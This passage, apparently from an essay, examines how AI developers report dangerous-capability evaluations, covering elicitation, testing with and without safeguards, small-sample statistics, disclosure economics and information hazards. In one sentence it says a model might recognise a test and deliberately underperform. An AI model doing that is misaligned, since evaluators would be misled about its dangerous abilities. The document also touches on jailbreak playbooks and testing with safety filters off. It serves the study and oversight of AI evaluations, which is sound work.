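| One set of Meta's cyber tests | 5% | 100% (outside researchers) | Better elicitation |

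The VCT questions ask the model to troubleshoot laboratory work. The model had to pick the single correct answer from a list in OpenAI's version. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct statement and no others. On a question with five options, a random guess would succeed 20% of the time in OpenAI's version and about 3% of the time in the harder one, which has 31 possible sets of answers.

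Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of problem. In SecureBio's results, o3 scored nine points higher. Reed and colleagues think the models may have tied in OpenAI's test because it used the easier format, where scores can level off even as models become more able. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

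OpenAI did not hide the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. But OpenAI did not warn readers about how the format could affect the result. It gave a clear warning of this kind in the same report for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that an omission can matter even when the scores are accurate. The report compared the model's results on six biology and chemistry tests only with those of other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison on VCT favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test than it did.

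These scores are now out of date. SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they exceeded all the expert human scores on its tests of biological knowledge. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol then beat every earlier model SecureBio had tested, according to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Leading models now look better than experts on such tests whether questions have one correct answer or several. Design choices of this kind still matter for the harder tests, which models do not yet clearly pass and on which the remaining below-threshold claims depend.

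The AI research scores of 0.15 and 0.72 differed because of the number of attempts. If 0.15 were the chance of success on each task, and each attempt were independent, about eight attempts would be enough to reach 0.72. The real test probably didn't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows that nothing unusual is needed to explain the increase. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at such tasks, reasoning that developers could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often. According to Stein-Perlman, both Anthropic and OpenAI were allowing one attempt by mid-2025.

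RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on part of it, against 0.21 for the earlier Sonnet 3.6. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, so the gap between the two teams' scores for that model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

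Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's but did not explain why. Stein-Perlman assumes Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allows that there may have been a good reason. Without an explanation, a reader can't tell whether the score of 0.24 reflects the model's ability or the effort put into testing it.

Some of that effort now comes from outside the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* appears alongside a list of METR's evaluations of new models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR did some of these evaluations in partnership with the developers. They give readers a second measurement of some abilities, but not biological ones, because METR mainly tests how well models work on their own.

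Stein-Perlman calls these examples of bad elicitation "cherry-picked" and says a systematic analysis is impossible because companies hide most of what they do. The table therefore shows how large the effect of a hidden choice can be, but not how large it usually is. It is still a reason to be wary of any score only slightly below a threshold.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A developer can also choose whether to test a model with its safeguards, meaning its trained refusals and the filters that block some questions or answers. Testing without them measures what the model could do for someone who got around them, and testing with them measures how well they work.

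Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish both. The four possible combinations of results call for different decisions:

| | The public version refuses dangerous requests | The public version often complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No dangerous ability without safeguards** | Low risk, probably even if anyone can download the model | Possibly safe to release, but the next model will need better safeguards |
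| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | Possibly safe to offer through the company's own servers, if the company protects the model from theft and tampering | Stronger safeguards needed before any release |

A single low score on a dangerous test could come from three of these four cells, since a refusal counts as a failure.

Bowen and colleagues tested their approach on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which are mild enough that models rarely refuse them. They then rewrote the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with about 50% of these, while OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10% to 15%. With only 39 requests, the differences among the last three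 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and GPT-4o is too large to be explained that way.

The two OpenAI models answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, against 55% for Claude and 45% for Gemini. If the highest acceptable score were 60%, GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release, and o1 might be acceptable with its existing safeguards. If the limit were 80%, all four models might be acceptable. Bowen and colleagues offer both limits as illustrations, and a reader who didn't know which one a company used could not tell whether the scores were acceptable.

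A review of company practice in early 2025 found large differences in how companies handled safeguards in testing. OpenAI's report on o1 gave results both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it still refused, and did not report results with safeguards. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but the model still refused some requests.

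A claim that a model is below the danger threshold depends on the test without safeguards, because if the model can't do anything dangerous without them, its refusals don't matter. A claim that a dangerous model is safe to release also depends on tests of its refusals. Bowen and colleagues reply to the objection that a company needs only one good argument for safety by saying that tests of refusals show whether the safeguards will work on the next model, which may be more dangerous. That is a good reason for a company to run both tests, even when its claim about the current model needs only one.

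Another objection is that making a version of a model without safeguards creates something worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues think strict security can manage this risk. Anthropic already makes such versions for some of its biology tests, so reporting the results adds little risk.

In early 2025, outside testers mostly saw models with safeguards on, according to Bowen and colleagues, but they have since gained some access to models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI switched off the filters that block biological content for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, and SecureBio's experts later examined a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails. These are different levels of access, because a model with its filters off may still refuse requests as it was trained to. A report needs to specify which level the testers had.

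Bowen and colleagues accept that full disclosure may be too dangerous. They propose that companies at least publish whether a model crossed each threshold, even without exact scores, and give the details to a government body. This recommendation is weaker than it looks, because the invented report already meets the public minimum and also includes the score.

### The hidden facts of the invented report

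Suppose someone now learns the test details behind the invented report's 12.5%. The test had 40 questions, and the model answered 5 correctly. The model had one attempt at each question and no tools, such as web search or software for analysing DNA.

The small number of questions is the easiest problem to measure. The developer wants to know how the model would do on all questions of this kind, and the 40 in the test are only a sample. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. A common method for small samples is the Wilson interval. If p is the share of questions that the model got right, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

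(p + z<sup>2</sup>/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z<sup>2</sup>/4n<sup>2</sup>)) / (1 + z<sup>2</sup>/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for 5 correct answers out of 40 is (0.173 ± 0.113) / 1.096, or about 5.5% to 26%. The 20% threshold is well inside that range. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would get 5 or fewer of the 40 questions right about 16% of the time.

If the model had got 50 right out of 400, the score would still be 12.5%, but the interval would be about 10% to 16%. A model with a true rate of 20% would score that low less than once in a thousand tests. The published sentences would be the same for both tests, although only the larger one gives good evidence that the model is below the threshold.

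The published sentence is true if, as the developer could argue, the threshold applies to the score on these particular 40 questions, because 12.5% is below 20% whatever the interval. But the threshold is there to support a conclusion about what the model could do for an attacker, who would ask other questions.

The interval also assumes that the grading was correct. The threshold is 8 correct answers out of 40, so a model at the threshold would score only 5 if the grader wrongly rejected three good answers. Refusals could have the same effect. If the model had refused to answer 15 of the questions, it would have got 5 right out of the 25 it tried, which is exactly the 20% threshold.

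A single run cannot show how much a score would rise if the model were allowed more attempts. If the model has a 12.5% chance of solving each question every time it tries, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.875<sup>10</sup>, or about 26%, so with ten attempts it would solve about 74% of the questions at least once. But if it always solves the same five questions and never solves the others, ten attempts would leave the score at 12.5%.

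| How the model gets 12.5% | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 12.5% chance on every question | 12.5% | about 74% |
| A 50% chance on ten questions, none on the other 30 | 12.5% | about 25% |
| Always right on five questions, always wrong on the other 35 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A model with either of the first two patterns would exceed the threshold if ten attempts counted. The developer could find out which pattern the model has by rerunning the test a few times, which takes little work compared with writing new questions.

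Whether ten attempts should count depends on whether the user can tell which one worked. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attack worked and try again, so the best of ten attempts is a fair measure of the help they would get. A novice asking about virology may not be able to pick out the one correct answer among ten, and each wrong one could waste weeks in the laboratory, so the single-attempt score may be more accurate for them. A developer who allowed one attempt for this reason could explain that in a sentence.

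No formula can correct for testing a model without tools. A real user would probably have web search, and perhaps specialised software, and the only way to learn how much these help the model is to run the test with them. Using 400 questions instead of 40 would narrow the interval, but the result would still apply only to a model without tools.

The developer could have replaced its first sentence with "The model answered 5 of 40 questions correctly, with one attempt at each and no tools." The new sentence is hardly longer, and any reader with some knowledge of statistics could have seen from it that the test could not support the conclusion.

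### When the model never succeeds

Developers sometimes report that a model never produced the dangerous result. How much this proves depends on the number of trials, as in the earlier example of the 100 harmless answers.

If the true rate of success is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If the model in the invented report had got none of its 40 questions right, the bound would be about 7%, well below the 20% threshold. Kaur calculates that no harmful answers in 520 prompts is still consistent with a rate as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174.

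Kaur's evidential ceiling also depends on which two models the reader is trying to tell apart. The example of 100 harmless answers compared a worrying model with one that never gives harmful answers. Kaur sets a harder task and compares a model that gives harmful answers at some worrying rate p with a model that does so at half that rate, since halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If neither model is more likely at the start, and the test finds no harmful answers, the odds that the model is the worrying one fall to:

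((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))<sup>n</sup>

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For a test of that size, if the worrying rate is 1%, the odds fall to about 0.07, and a reader who started at 50% should now put the chance that the model is the worrying one at 7%. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the odds fall only to 0.77, and the reader's estimate drops to about 44%.

No harmful answers is the most reassuring result that such a test can give. Once the developer has fixed the largest number of prompts it can afford, the formula therefore gives the most reassurance available, which is the ceiling. Adding up the same answers differently cannot raise it. Kaur calculates the number of independent prompts a developer would need for different amounts of reassurance:

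| Worrying rate | Odds cut to a half | Odds cut to a tenth | Odds cut to a hundredth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is dangerous, it should want those odds cut to a hundredth. That takes 915 prompts at a rate of 1%, which is easy, and about 92,000 at 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 questions.

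A developer limited to 100,000 prompts can't even halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about one in 70,000. Kaur doesn't claim that help with weapons is that rare. Nobody has good estimates, and a stricter definition of a harmful answer would raise the rate. But if the rate is that low, the developer needs another kind of evidence.

The same method applies to the invented report's result. Five correct answers out of 40 are about 1.9 times as likely from a model with a true rate of 10% as from one with a true rate of 20%. For 50 out of 400, the ratio is about 700. Both results are 12.5%, so a reader who has only the published percentage cannot tell whether the evidence for the lower rate is weak or very strong.

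These calculations treat every trial as independent, which usually overstates the evidence. Testers often write many questions as variations on a few templates, and a model that fails one variation will probably fail the others. The standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are. If the 40 invented questions came in four groups of ten, with a ρ of 0.1, they would provide about as much evidence as 21 independent questions.

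Kaur found a real example in the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The true rate per prompt is probably between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. Users would care about the rate per response, which could be anything from about 0.2% to 1.2% if all the harmful responses came from those four prompts.

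Trials are counted differently in expert red-teaming. A virologist who spends a day questioning a model, choosing each question based on the last answer, has carried out one trial, even if the day included a hundred questions. Kaur shows that one such trial can still be very informative. Suppose an expert would succeed 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% of the time with an acceptable one. A single failure by the expert would cut the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of their previous value. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 questions at a rate of 0.1% to do the same.

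If the expert would succeed with the acceptable model 85% of the time, five separate failures would be weaker evidence than that single one. Readers therefore need to know how often the method succeeds against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones. Both figures in this example are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones would be hard to estimate.

Developers could estimate how often a test detects an ability by running it on a model they know has that ability, known as a positive control. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers find the ability in them. Even a published detection rate could be too optimistic, because the model being evaluated may recognise the test and deliberately underperform, while the reference model may not have done so.

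## Why readers cannot tell a true hazard claim from a false one

A developer with a good test could settle many of these doubts by publishing the number of questions and the elicitation and grading methods. If it doesn't publish them, readers may suspect that the test was bad. Economists modeled the same problem between sellers and buyers in the early 1980s and showed when this suspicion is justified.

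### When silence means the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller who knows how good a product is and buyers who do not. The seller can reveal as much or as little as he likes but cannot lie, because anyone can check his statements afterwards at no cost. Grossman's example is a box containing between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers who see no label should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

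Suppose five developers have run tests that deserve ratings of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, where 0 is worthless and 1 is as good as a test can be. If all five keep their details secret, readers can only give each of them the average, 0.5. The developers at 0.7 and 0.9 would do better by publishing. Once they have, the average of the other three is 0.3, so the developer at 0.5 publishes too. That leaves an average of 0.2, so the developer at 0.3 publishes. Only the developer at 0.1 is still silent, and readers can infer from its silence that its tests are the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

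Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, so his best strategy is to disclose everything that matters. Buyers can reason this way without any experience of the salesman, because they only have to think about his motives.

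The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If a model report said only that a score was below a 20% threshold, a reader following Grossman and Milgrom would assume that it was just below 20%. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only a few of a salesman's many pieces of data. The salesman picks the best few, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one he was shown. If a developer ran thirty tests and described ten, a reader could likewise assume that the other twenty results were no better than the worst of the ten.

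If these results applied to evaluations, false hazard claims would do little damage, because readers would give every silent developer the lowest rating. A law requiring disclosure would also add nothing to a law against lying, the comparison that interested Grossman. But the results hold only if every seller can disclose without loss and buyers notice when a seller is withholding something. In Milgrom's model, buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He left the case where they cannot for others to explore.

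### Hiding among the honest

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price without changing its future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager may have no information, and investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is ignorant or hiding something. Managers therefore disclose news only if it is better than a certain cut-off. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, worked out how the cut-off moves.

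In a simple example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller investigates a product and occasionally gets inconclusive results. The seller reports good results but stays silent about bad ones. Buyers cannot tell him from an honest seller who learned nothing, so they think slightly better of the bad product than they should.

In *How Often Do Managers Withhold Information?*, Marinovic describes the model more broadly. The manager wants the highest possible share price but sometimes "cannot or is not willing to disclose" for outside reasons. A developer whose test really is too dangerous to publish is in the same position.

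This version for evaluations uses numbers invented for illustration. The quality of developers' tests is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each developer knows how good its own tests are. A share *h* of developers cannot safely publish, whatever the quality of their tests. The others publish only if doing so raises their rating. Readers know all this, but they cannot tell which silent developers have a real hazard.

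Let *x* be the rating that readers give to silent developers, which is the average quality of the silent group. A developer that is free to publish stays silent only if its quality is below *x*, so *x* is also the cut-off. The silent group consists of the developers with a real hazard, a share *h* with an average quality of 1/2, and the developers that are hiding, a share (1 − h)x with an average quality of x/2. The average for the whole group is:

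x = (h/2 + (1 − h)x<sup>2</sup>/2) / (h + (1 − h)x)

This rearranges to (1 − h)x<sup>2</sup> + 2hx − h = 0, and the positive solution is:

x = √h / (1 + √h)

The silent share, h + (1 − h)x, then simplifies to √h. Developers with a real hazard are a share *h* of all developers, so they make up √h of the silent group, and the other 1 − √h have no real hazard.

| Developers with a real hazard (h) | Cut-off (x) | All silent developers | Silent without a real hazard | Their share of the silent group |
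| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 16% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 21% | 29% |

When a quarter of developers have a real hazard, the worst third of those free to publish also stay silent, and they make up half of the silent group. When only 4% have a real hazard, readers rate silence much lower, so only the worst sixth of the free developers stay silent. But because so few developers have a real hazard, these free developers make up 80% of the silent group. As real hazards become rarer, a smaller share of the free developers stay silent, but any given hazard claim is more likely to be false.

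This hurts honest developers. When *h* is 25%, a developer with a perfect test and a real hazard gets a rating of 0.33, the same as the worst developer in the group.

In the model, the chance that a silent developer has a real hazard is √h, so the two sides of the dispute can read the same report and disagree because they assume different values of *h*. Someone who believes that 4% of developers have a real hazard should give a hazard claim a 20% chance of being true, and someone who believes the figure is 50% should give it 71%. Reading the report cannot resolve the disagreement, since a developer would publish the same sentence with or without a real hazard. Readers could in principle estimate *h* by squaring the share of developers that stay silent, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

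In the model so far, a developer publishes either the whole test or none of it. In practice each detail has its own *h*. Perhaps half of developers could not safely publish their prompts, but hardly any could have a good safety reason to hide the number of questions. If only 1% had one, nine out of ten developers that kept the number secret would have no real hazard. The invented report withholds "the test" in a single sentence, so readers give the number of questions the same benefit of the doubt as the prompts. A sceptical reader should judge each missing detail separately, and assume the worst about those that would be harmless to publish.

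### A reviewer and a penalty

Only someone who sees the withheld material can tell the two groups of silent developers apart. Suppose that a reviewer looks at every silent developer's test and exposes a false hazard claim with probability *r*. The reviewer never accuses an honest developer, and readers learn the true quality of any test that was hidden behind a false claim. The developers that remain silent and unexposed are then a share *h* with a real hazard and a share (1 − h)(1 − r)x without one. The earlier formula for the cut-off still works if *h* is replaced by:

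h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − r))

With *h* at 25% and a reviewer who catches half of the false claims, this comes to 0.4. Undetected hiding falls from 25% of all developers to about 14.5%, and false claims fall from half of the silent group to about 37%. But the cut-off rises from 0.33 to about 0.39, so more developers try to hide, 29% of the total, up from 25%. The reviewer's checks lead readers to rate silent developers higher, which benefits the dishonest ones as well as the honest ones. Developers also lose nothing by trying, because one that gets caught receives the rating it would have had if it had published.

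A penalty for exposure changes this. Let the penalty be *c*, measured on the same scale as the ratings, and let *S* be the rating of a silent developer that the reviewer has not exposed. A developer of quality *q* gains by hiding if:

(1 − r)S + r(q − c) > q

The cut-off is therefore S − rc/(1 − r), which falls as the penalty grows. These are the results when *h* is 25%:

| Arrangement | Cut-off | Developers that try to hide | Undetected | Rating of unexposed silence |
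| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reviewer | 0.33 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.33 |
| Reviewer catches half, no penalty | 0.39 | 29.1% | 14.5% | 0.39 |
| The same, penalty 0.1 | 0.29 | 21.9% | 11.0% | 0.39 |
| The same, penalty 0.2 | 0.21 | 15.5% | 7.7% | 0.41 |
| The same, penalty 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

At a penalty of 0.5, nobody makes a false claim, and developers with a real hazard get the rating they deserve on average. The penalty needed to reach this point is (1 − r)/(2r), where r is the share of false claims the reviewer catches. It falls to about 0.06 if the reviewer catches 90% of false claims but rises to 4.5 if the reviewer catches only 10%. A penalty of 4.5 is more than four times the difference between the best and worst possible ratings.

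Reviewers would sometimes wrongly reject a true hazard claim. A large penalty for false claims would then fall on developers that had no safe way to avoid it, and might push some of them to publish dangerous material. Increasing the chance of detecting false claims is therefore safer than increasing the penalty, if reviewers can do it without making more mistakes.

Grossman also suggests that sellers who cannot prove their quality offer a warranty against a failure that everyone can see. A lawyer cannot easily show a client how good he is, but he can offer to charge $1,000 if he loses and $10,000 if he wins. A bad lawyer would lose money on that offer. Buyers stop caring about quality only if the warranty covers their whole loss when the product fails. A developer could promise compensation if its supposedly harmless model helped someone make a weapon, but no company could cover the damage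 from a pandemic. The failure might also be hard to trace to the model.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The model assumed that hazard is unrelated to quality. But a realistic test of weapons knowledge probably contains more dangerous material than a poor one, in which case silence is partly a sign of a good test. Suppose the chance of a real hazard rises steadily from zero for the worst test to 50% for the best, so that the average is still 25%. The rating of a silent developer then rises from 0.33 to about 0.39. This makes hiding more attractive, and fewer of the developers with poor tests have a real hazard to report. About 35% of all developers now hide, and they make up 58% of the silent group.

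In this model, silence never indicates above-average quality, however strongly hazard and quality are linked. Every developer that publishes has a quality above the cut-off, which equals the average quality of the silent group, so published tests are better on average than hidden ones. Anyone who treats silence as a good sign has to argue that developers without a real hazard usually publish even when it hurts them.

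Some might do so to protect their reputation. Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the same buyers again, to make the case for hiding as strong as possible. But AI companies release several models a year to much the same readers, regulators and customers, so a company caught making a false hazard claim may lose credibility for years. This loss works like the penalty in the table, and it also depends on the chance of getting caught.

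Jung and Kwon suggest how outsiders might detect that a manager has been withholding information. If investors learn bad news on their own, and the manager then releases information showing that things are not as bad as they feared, he evidently had that information all along. Similarly, an AI company might call its test details too dangerous to publish, then publish some of them as soon as a critic claims that the model can do something alarming. That would be good evidence against the original hazard claim, unless the information had become harmless in the meantime.

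The model also assumes that developers know how good their tests are. A team that sincerely overrates its test has no reason to hide it, so the model supports the accusation of bad faith but has little bearing on honest mistakes. Finally, the model assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence, an assumption that several studies have tested.

### Do people read silence as bad news?

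Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory game in which one player could choose to reveal private information to another. Contrary to the predictions of Grossman and Milgrom, the informed players revealed good information and withheld bad information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected the receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

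Hiding can become much more common when readers are not sceptical enough. In the illustration with *h* at 25%, suppose readers trust silent developers completely and assign them the overall average quality of 0.5. Every free developer below 0.5 would then hide, raising the share of all developers who hide from 25% to 37.5%. The true average quality of the silent group would be 0.35, so readers would overrate it by 0.15.

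Outside the laboratory, a later version of *How Often Do Managers Withhold Information?* fits a model of this type to managers' annual earnings forecasts. It estimates that managers face some outside obstacle to disclosure 35% of the time, and that those who have information withhold it 17% of the time. Among silent managers, 24% have something they could have disclosed. The simple formula above, with *h* at 35%, would predict that 37% of managers who face no obstacle hide information and that they make up 41% of the silent group.

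The forecasting model follows managers over time and does not assume that quality is spread evenly, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, managers seem to hide much less than the simple model predicts. One reason is that managers care about the share price and investors become more sceptical after a missing forecast. The paper estimates that this cuts strategic withholding by a third. Investors also get regular feedback, because the company eventually reports its actual earnings. Readers of model reports seldom find out how good a withheld test was, so they are more like the laboratory players who got no feedback.

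People can also be too suspicious. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016), in *Classified or Coverup?*, tested how readers react to blacked-out passages in official documents about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed a fuel-tank explosion, but a popular conspiracy theory holds that the US Navy shot the plane down by accident. In the first of two experiments, 2,524 online participants read a balanced summary of both accounts. Some then read three documents supporting the official account, others read the same documents with black boxes added, and a control group read recipes. The boxes covered only blank space, so both sets of documents contained the same words.

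Participants then rated their belief in the conspiracy from 1 to 6, averaging 2.60 in the control group, 2.32 among those who read the clean documents and 2.52 among those who saw black boxes. The boxes removed about 70% of the documents' reassuring effect, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from chance. A second experiment also found stronger conspiracy beliefs among people who saw the boxes. Nyhan and colleagues report that the lack of a stated reason for the redactions does not seem to explain the effect, so adding "withheld for safety" might not have helped.

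The difference between the two groups of readers was small, at 0.15 standard deviations, and distrust of the government over a plane crash may not carry over to AI companies. Still, the experiments suggest that people are more suspicious of a visible gap than of silence, which could explain why the laboratory players were too trusting and these readers were not. Nobody seems to have tested this on model reports. If it holds there, a developer that marks its redactions may lose more trust than one that leaves out the same details without mentioning them.

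## Why publishing evaluation methods can do harm

The model of silent developers took for granted that some tests really are too dangerous to publish. Defenders of secrecy have reasons for believing this, and for thinking that it is worse to publish a dangerous detail than to withhold a harmless one. Their argument has five parts:

1. Some test materials and elicitation methods would directly help an attacker.
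2. Nobody can take them back after publication.
3. The resulting harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision.
4. Details that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.
5. When many people hold a secret, the least cautious of them decides whether to release it.

A developer that accepted this whole argument would withhold anything that might be dangerous, even if outsiders could then no longer check its conclusions. Each part of the argument is true of some test details, but people disagree about how many.

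### Direct help to an attacker

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian industry department that includes the Canadian AI Safety Institute, advises testers to publish as much as possible by default, but makes exceptions. Tests of dangerous knowledge may need detailed questions and answers about how to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Testers who published everything about how they got past a model's refusals would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook".

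The *Singapore Consensus* warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive, but it is less concerned about ordinary testing. A company or country that finds that a new system could help criminals worldwide may have good reason to tell others, so that they can reduce the risk.

Elicitation methods are easy to misuse because the user does not have to understand them. *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) discusses what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls "technique propagation". It matters little if a few specialists know how to cheat a coin-operated phone booth, but a lot if someone writes a program that lets anyone with a mobile phone call for free. A jailbreak prompt resembles the program, since anyone can paste it into a chat window. A virology protocol is more like the specialists' trick, because using it still takes a laboratory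 and skill.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that whether attackers could find the same material without the developer's help depends on who they are. A few highly skilled attackers probably already know anything that is easy to discover, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. A large number of unskilled attackers might never discover it on their own, so publicising it can be risky. The paper considers a detail highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. Textbook questions would rarely meet that standard, but a protocol that experts wrote specially for a test might.

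A developer can fix a weakness in its model before publishing the prompt that exposed it. The fix protects models that run on the company's own servers, but not copies that people have already downloaded. The same prompt may also succeed against another company's model.

### Publication is permanent

A developer that withholds a detail can still publish it later, but publication cannot be undone. According to Lewis and colleagues, late attempts at secrecy can make things worse, because bad actors can learn from a public row over whether a paper should have appeared which approaches experts fear most. Information can also become more dangerous after publication. For example, the published genome of a dangerous organism becomes a greater risk as it gets cheaper to build organisms from their genetic code. When nobody knows how hazardous something is, Lewis and colleagues usually recommend caution,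 since underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it.

Releasing a model can be permanent too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that a developer often cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, the numbers people need to run it on their own computers. If secrecy keeps an outside critic from finding a serious flaw in the test, and the company then releases the weights, that secrecy has contributed to a mistake nobody can undo.

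Withholding a detail is temporary only if someone later reconsiders the decision. A hazard claim with no review date will probably last as long as the company wants to keep it. Lewis and colleagues write that information clarifying how great a hazard is has high value, which is a reason to show material whose hazard is uncertain to a qualified outsider soon, even if nobody should publish it yet.

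### Who bears the risk

Publishing a test mostly benefits researchers and people who follow AI policy, but a pandemic would harm everyone. It is therefore hard to justify publication on the grounds that the research community is willing to accept the risk.

As an invented example, suppose that publishing a full set of virology questions would do 1 unit of good, but has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an outbreak that does 100,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 100 units, so the developer should withhold the questions. Publishing them would be worthwhile only if the chance were below one in 100,000. Now suppose that the developer publishes only the number of questions, which has a one in a billion chance of leading to the same outbreak. The expected harm is 0.0001 units, so publishing the number is clearly worthwhile even if it does much less good than publishing the questions would.

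With stakes this high, a developer could justify withholding almost anything by saying that the danger is not quite zero, so it has to estimate the chance of harm from each detail. It also has to count the people who would suffer if a flawed test led to the release of a dangerous model, who did not choose that risk either. Publishing the number of questions would be worth 10 units if it gave critics a one in 10,000 chance of preventing an equally bad outbreak.

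### Harmless pieces that add up

Many dangerous projects need several pieces of information, which Lewis and colleagues compare to the pieces of a puzzle. A single piece is less hazardous if many others are still unknown, and the most hazardous piece is the hardest to find. That piece may be practical know-how, which tests such as the VCT measure.

If one report mentions the laboratory step at which a model did better than experts, another names the software that made the difference, and a third prints a sample prompt, someone who read all three would know what to ask the model and how. None of these details would be much use alone. ISED therefore advises evaluators to consider what readers could infer from the information they publish about adversarial testing.

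Even a statement with no technical content can contribute to harm. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. Japan inferred from the Geneva protocols, in which countries publicly renounced biological weapons, that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and it developed and used them in the Second World War. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own bioterror programme.

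Taken to its limit, this reasoning would forbid the developer to publish its conclusion, since "our model may help people make biological weapons" also draws attention to a possibility. Developers publish such statements anyway, so they evidently accept that some small hazards are worth the benefit. A developer that withholds a harmless-looking detail on these grounds should be able to explain, at least to a confidential reviewer, what dangerous information the detail could reveal when combined with others. Some details, such as the fact that a test had 40 questions, seem unlikely to help anyone build a weapon even in combination.

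### The least cautious person decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The "unilateralist's curse" is the tendency for groups to take such actions too often when any member can act alone.

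The curse does not require anyone to be selfish or reckless. Let V be the true value of publishing a secret, which is negative if publication would do more harm than good. Each of N people who hold the secret estimates V with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, each holder correctly stays silent with probability F(−V). The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

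1 − F(−V)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. Each holder then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication is a good idea.

| People who hold the secret | Chance that at least one publishes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
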